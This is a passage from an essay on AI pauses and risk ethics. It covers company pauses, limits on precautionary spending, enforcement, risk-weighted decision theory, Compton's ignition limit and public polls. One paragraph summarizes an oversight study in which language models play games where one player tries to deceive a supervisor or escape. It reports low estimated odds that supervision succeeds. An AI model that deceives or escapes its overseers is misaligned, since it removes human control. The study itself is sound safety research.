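It is harder to judge how much a company loses by pausing. OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but nobody has put a figure on the loss. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a broker also recommended them that day, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

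A company may gain from a slowdown. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that investors would see a clearer path to profit if AI companies spent less on ever more expensive models. More cynically, manton argues that Anthropic would keep earning billions from its existing products while its competitors paused. If so, the pauses of 2026 are poor evidence that companies would make sacrifices for safety.

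Short voluntary pauses also cannot show what would happen if a pause lasted longer than a company's lead, or if a government imposed one on companies that objected. Google kept releasing models, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and November 18. Nobody has measured how much the pauses reduced the risk from superintelligence. Closing a gap in a computer network makes today's agents easier to contain, but a much more capable system might find another way out.

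An agreement among competitors to slow down could also count as illegal collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law would remove that doubt and bind companies that refused to join.

Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That would remove the danger of an authoritarian state getting there first, so anyone who opposes a pause only for that reason should want a treaty. Anyone who accepts the other two reasons would still oppose a pause.

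### When precaution could use up everything

A precaution that works can still cost too much. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, asks what would limit spending on existential risk if extinction outweighed every other loss. People rarely know how likely such a disaster is or what would prevent it, and they can always fund another study. With an ordinary danger, they eventually stop studying because making a decision matters more than further certainty. With extinction, nothing else would seem important enough to justify stopping. Like a black hole, each existential risk would then draw in the money and effort people need for everything else.

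In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Häggström said that he and others who worry about existential risk want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe answers that they need to justify this moderation. If the size of the loss is the reason to start funding research, it is still a reason to fund more after the first billion dollars.

Even someone who cares only about survival has reason to limit spending on AI safety. A society that closed its schools and hospitals to pay for it would soon run out of healthy, educated researchers and would have nothing left for preventing pandemics or nuclear war. But this reasoning justifies spending on health and education only as much as survival requires, which is far from most people's idea of a good society.

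Munthe proposes two less severe limits. One is to look for an option that is "good enough". A government deciding whether to allow a new technology could choose among many amounts of further study, from none to a permanent refusal. If one amount is good enough, doing less is irresponsible and doing more is much harder to justify. For example, he would not give up clean water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to prepare for a distant chance of moving humanity to other stars.

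The difficulty is deciding what "good enough" means. Munthe prefers a fixed standard, though he doesn't say what it should be, for two reasons. If the standard were a compromise among the available options, an enormous possible loss would pull it toward spending everything. Comparing options can also mislead when all of them are good or all are bad. People who already live 300 years can reasonably be very cautious about a risky treatment that might extend life to 400, but that reasoning doesn't suit people who live only 30 and might reach 40.

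Munthe also proposes a practical limit, which is to decide in advance when to finish a huge project and when to give up. Otherwise, people are reluctant to begin, and once they have begun, they keep finding reasons to continue. The exact stopping points can be somewhat arbitrary, so long as they let people take reasonable precautions without being consumed by them. He considers this slightly more promising than looking for a good-enough option.

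Applied to AI, it favors measures with a review date. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has one, although a regulator could extend the wait. Casar and Sanders want a permanent ban. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for ending its prohibition but no date, so it could last forever if scientists never agreed.

A fixed date is risky too, because it may arrive just as researchers discover a serious danger. A government could require new evidence for any extension, but a person who thinks extinction outweighs everything can always argue that the evidence justifies another. Munthe's practical limit works only if people accept that other things matter enough to justify stopping. For someone who gives extinction a very large but finite weight, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already sets a limit, though Jones's large budgets show that it may not be an early one.

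### Power to enforce a ban

Enforcement has its own dangers. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from new competitors. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025.

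The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that AI companies are about to capture their regulators. He argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and distrust the industry. But a permanent ban could outlast the public's attention.

A worldwide ban would need much stronger powers than an audit of a few companies. Inspectors would have to find hidden computing centers, and governments would need a way to stop a country that refused to obey. If those powers led to a permanent dictatorship, the ban would cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent, since humanity would lose control of its future to a few people instead of a machine. If a ban lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 4% but created a 2% risk of permanent dictatorship, the total risk would fall by about four percentage points instead of six. If the risk of dictatorship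 were above about 6%, the ban would do more harm than good.

Leaving AI companies alone could also concentrate power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says commercial competition helps prevent this, but in Tan's model competition ends with one winner that dominates everyone else. Which danger is greater depends on how close the real race is to winner-takes-all and how much power the enforcers need.

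Legislators can limit that power by letting companies appeal to the courts, keeping testing separate from the authority to punish, and making emergency powers expire unless a vote renews them. These protections are much easier to apply to a national licensing law than to a worldwide ban, because no international court could reliably restrain the governments strong enough to enforce the ban.

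## How much risk is acceptable, and who may accept it?

Two people can agree that superintelligence carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but still disagree about whether to build it because one of them cares more about avoiding the worst outcome. Even if both would take the gamble for themselves, they might doubt that anyone has the right to take it for eight billion other people.

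### The same odds, different choices

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice, risk-weighted expected utility, allows for such disagreements. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of a man choosing between a dull but stable job, which has a utility of 4 for him, and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so the classical theory narrowly favors it, but Buchak thinks he could reasonably turn it down.

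In her theory, a person treats a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible gains. At the start-up, the man is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of a final 1. If he is cautious, he gives each gain less weight than its probability, for example by squaring it. The 80% becomes 64%, the 30% becomes 9%, and the start-up is worth only 3.10, so he takes the stable job. A more adventurous person might take square roots instead, making the start-up worth 4.88.

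Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the development of superintelligence. Someone who squares that probability when making a decision gives survival a weight of 0.9801 and catastrophe a weight of 0.0199. She still believes the risk is 1%, but it counts as about 2% in her decision.

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small risk, so a precaution that requires only a small sacrifice becomes worth taking at about half the probability. For this person, the threshold for removing a tenth of the risk by sacrificing a two-thousandth of the possible loss falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. The same squaring would lower the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's first model from 97% to about 83%. These changes are moderate compared with those required under maximin.

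Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but not all. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019), she imagines someone who values success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer. That person would be too cautious if they chose law despite having a 98% chance of succeeding in music.

Attitudes to risk matter less when people can repeat a gamble. A cautious person might prefer a certain $4 to a coin flip for $10, but over a thousand flips almost anyone would choose the coin, because the winnings would be close to $5,000 rather than $4,000. Superintelligence is a single gamble with a terrible worst outcome, so people may still disagree about it even after they agree on the evidence.

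### When caution favors extinction

A cautious person also has to decide which outcome is worst. A future of endless misery could be worse than extinction, though many people assume extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, uses this possibility to argue that risk aversion can count against preventing extinction.

He imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund works to give humanity a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works to end humanity painlessly. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The probabilities are his own, and he admits they are speculative. The last column shows the effect of squaring.

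| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | about 99.8% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the long happy future by three in 10 billion. It also raises the chance of the long miserable one by one in 10 billion, because the effort might make the future long without making it happy. Under ordinary expected utility, the donation is good. But squaring makes the best future count for a million times less and the worst count for twice as much. The added risk of misery then outweighs the added chance of happiness, so a risk-averse donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

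This does not require extreme caution. Pettigrew's calculation works for a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. But it depends heavily on the long happy future being so unlikely. If that future's chance were above 60%, the squared probabilities would favor the Happy Future Fund.

One way to resist the conclusion is to reject Buchak's theory, which Pettigrew himself had opposed in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020). Another is to say that art and science make good futures better without making bad ones correspondingly worse, though Pettigrew finds this a little ad hoc. He returned to the argument in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, where his target is longtermists.

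Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a more practical reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If that reduces the chance of misery as much as hastening extinction would, it is the better choice whatever her attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully, since a voluntary movement would need everyone on Earth to take part. The realistic methods, such as war or dangerous AI, could leave survivors in the conditions she wanted to prevent.

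Their reply answers the case for hastening extinction, but a cautious person still has to compare extinction with other terrible outcomes. In the earlier example, a ban lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 4% but creates a 2% risk of permanent dictatorship. Under ordinary expected utility, the ban is worth having unless the dictatorship would be more than three times as bad as extinction. Squaring the probabilities lowers that threshold only to about 2.9. Two equally cautious people could therefore disagree about the ban because one thinks permanent dictatorship would be far worse than the other does.

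### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

People have faced a question about the end of humanity before, and one of them supposedly answered it with a number. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

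According to Nautilus, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By Buck's account, published in 1959, he would continue the work only if the calculated chance of disaster was below about three in a million, and he went ahead because it was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives this figure, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, nine times lower.

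There may never have been such a limit. After the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Hans Bethe, who had been in the Berkeley group, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that the bomb had no chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) describes a Los Alamos report that supports Bethe. The report found that even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters would lose energy too fast to sustain the reaction.

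If Bethe was right, the physicists looked for a mechanism and found that it could not work, by a large margin, so they were not gambling with three chances in a million. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. The physicists' case also shows a few people settling a question that concerned everyone, in secret, during a war.

### Limits for reactors, aircraft and AI

Regulators routinely set limits on the risks of dangerous technology. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the chance of reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year, and the Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour. The aviation limit is surprisingly lenient, since on two-hour flights it would allow one fatality in 50,000 flights,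 200 times the rate of serious accidents that Price and Connelly give for commercial aviation.

Neither limit is suitable for a risk to everyone. If 400 reactors only just met the nuclear limit, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Most of these accidents would kill few people or none, and engineers could learn from each one. The table shows how many people would die on average if the same odds applied to an event that killed everyone now alive.

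| Limit | What it was meant for | Average deaths if it applied to 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Damage to a reactor core | 800,000 a year |
| 3 in a million | Igniting the atmosphere, in one version of Compton's limit | 24,000 |
| 1 in 3 million | Igniting the atmosphere, in the other version | 2,700 |
| 1 in 10 million | Extinction by AI, as Price and Connelly suggest | 800 |

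Most estimates of the risk from AI are far above all of these limits. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for this century is more than 1,000 times the higher version of Compton's limit. Anyone who accepts such a limit therefore has to either oppose building superintelligence until the risk falls a great deal or argue that the estimates are far too high.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-author of the paper by Engels and colleagues, wants AI companies themselves to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, which he calls the "Compton constant". The blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it" and that they "have to calculate the percentage". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find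 the political will for global safety rules.

Engels and colleagues take a first step toward such a calculation by studying whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play games in which one player tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it, and they gave the players chess-style ratings. They then modeled a chain in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. When the strongest system was rated 400 points above the first supervisor, the estimated chance that supervision would succeed was 51.7% in a debating game, 10% in a game about finding malicious code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape.

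In the best of these games, supervision fails about 48% of the time, roughly 160,000 times the higher version of Compton's limit. Such a failure would be catastrophic only if the system also had harmful goals and enough power to achieve them, so the probability of catastrophe is not 48%. Engels and his co-authors also acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction estimates apply here too, and companies have a reason to report a low number. Still, if companies had to publish the calculation, outsiders could see which assumptions it relied on and challenge them, even if they distrusted the final percentage.

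### Agreeing to a shared risk

Even if the risk could be reliably estimated, a company would not have the right to accept it for everyone else. Most people think a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who agrees to it, but not on one who refuses, even if the odds are the same. By this reasoning, a company that builds a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone wrongs the people it endangers, however large the expected benefits.

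A similar idea appears in Roman law. Lane's *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* describes a law of 531, under the emperor Justinian, that required all guardians who shared an undivided guardianship of a child to consent before anyone could legally end it. Medieval lawyers expanded the maxim behind the law, "what touches all", into a broader principle, which is relevant here because few things would affect everyone as much as extinction.

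Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from people's attitudes to risk. He describes a hiker leading a group up a mountain, all roped together. If she climbs on and slips, they will all fall and be badly hurt. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five of the eight would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that anyone whose choice might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further, and thinks that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for him as though he were as cautious as a reasonable person can be.

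Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation, that the hiker should avoid a serious risk of harm to people who have not agreed to it. This also fits the surgeon, who may operate on a consenting patient without asking how cautious the patient is in general. They do not claim that this duty exists, only that it accounts for most people's intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does.

The main objection to requiring everyone's agreement is that it would forbid almost everything. People who live near a new power station or a busy road rarely agree to the danger individually, and among eight billion people, someone would refuse any proposal. Pettigrew himself accepts that a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

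Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. If superintelligence would cure cancer, some patients would die because of a ban, and they could object that they weren't consulted either. A defender of the ban might answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This answer is weaker when a government forbids others to develop a cure, because the government is then preventing a rescue, not just declining to attempt one. The Roman rule doesn't resolve the conflict, since it protected an arrangement that already existed. Letting any individual veto a decision would favor people who are content to wait if the veto applied to changes, but AI companies if it applied to bans.

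Superintelligence still differs from ordinary technology in important ways. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from driving. Accident victims can sue, and voters who turn against nuclear power can close the reactors. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to reverse the decision. The patient's complaint about delay is also easier to answer if a government can approve the technology later, though not for patients who die before then.

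A reasonable compromise is to require approval through a legitimate public process instead of from every individual. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for private individuals to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, but they make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies. A company's directors are neither, so a legislature has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public should accept. But a national legislature represents only its own voters. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so a vote in Congress could not express the agreement of everyone else.

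Future people cannot vote, and guessing what they would choose is difficult because their attitudes to risk may depend on what we decide. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. The second would be certain of a satisfied life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. Decisions about superintelligence could similarly affect who is born and how cautious they are. Mogensen, in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, also objects to basing decisions about future people on a cautious attitude that we attribute to them.

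### What the public says it wants

The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban, so opinion polls are relevant. US polls show broad support for regulation. In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens. It found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, cites a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters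 favored a careful approach.

Polls about more advanced AI often come from groups with a position on the issue. The Future of Life Institute published both the Statement and a survey of American adults in October 2025. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to the institute's summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds saw at least a 61% chance of "significant harm to humanity" if developers proceeded without proper safeguards. That phrase covers much more than extinction, and respondents had to imagine that the safeguards were missing.

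The most informative poll made people choose between policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most questions presented each option with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

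These answers count against both a race without rules and an immediate ban, but they do not settle how strict the standards should be, because someone who chose "safety standards" could have meant strict or lenient ones. A standard no developer could meet would work much like the Statement's conditional prohibition, while a lenient one might allow a company to launch a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe.

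None of these questions asked people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for longer lives or greater wealth. Economists and philosophers have instead calculated tolerable risks from models. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, and Jones and Bostrom use models of their own. The results depend on the preferences assumed in the models, which may not be the public's. Surveys in many countries could ask people whether they would accept specific odds, benefits and delays. They would also test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble.
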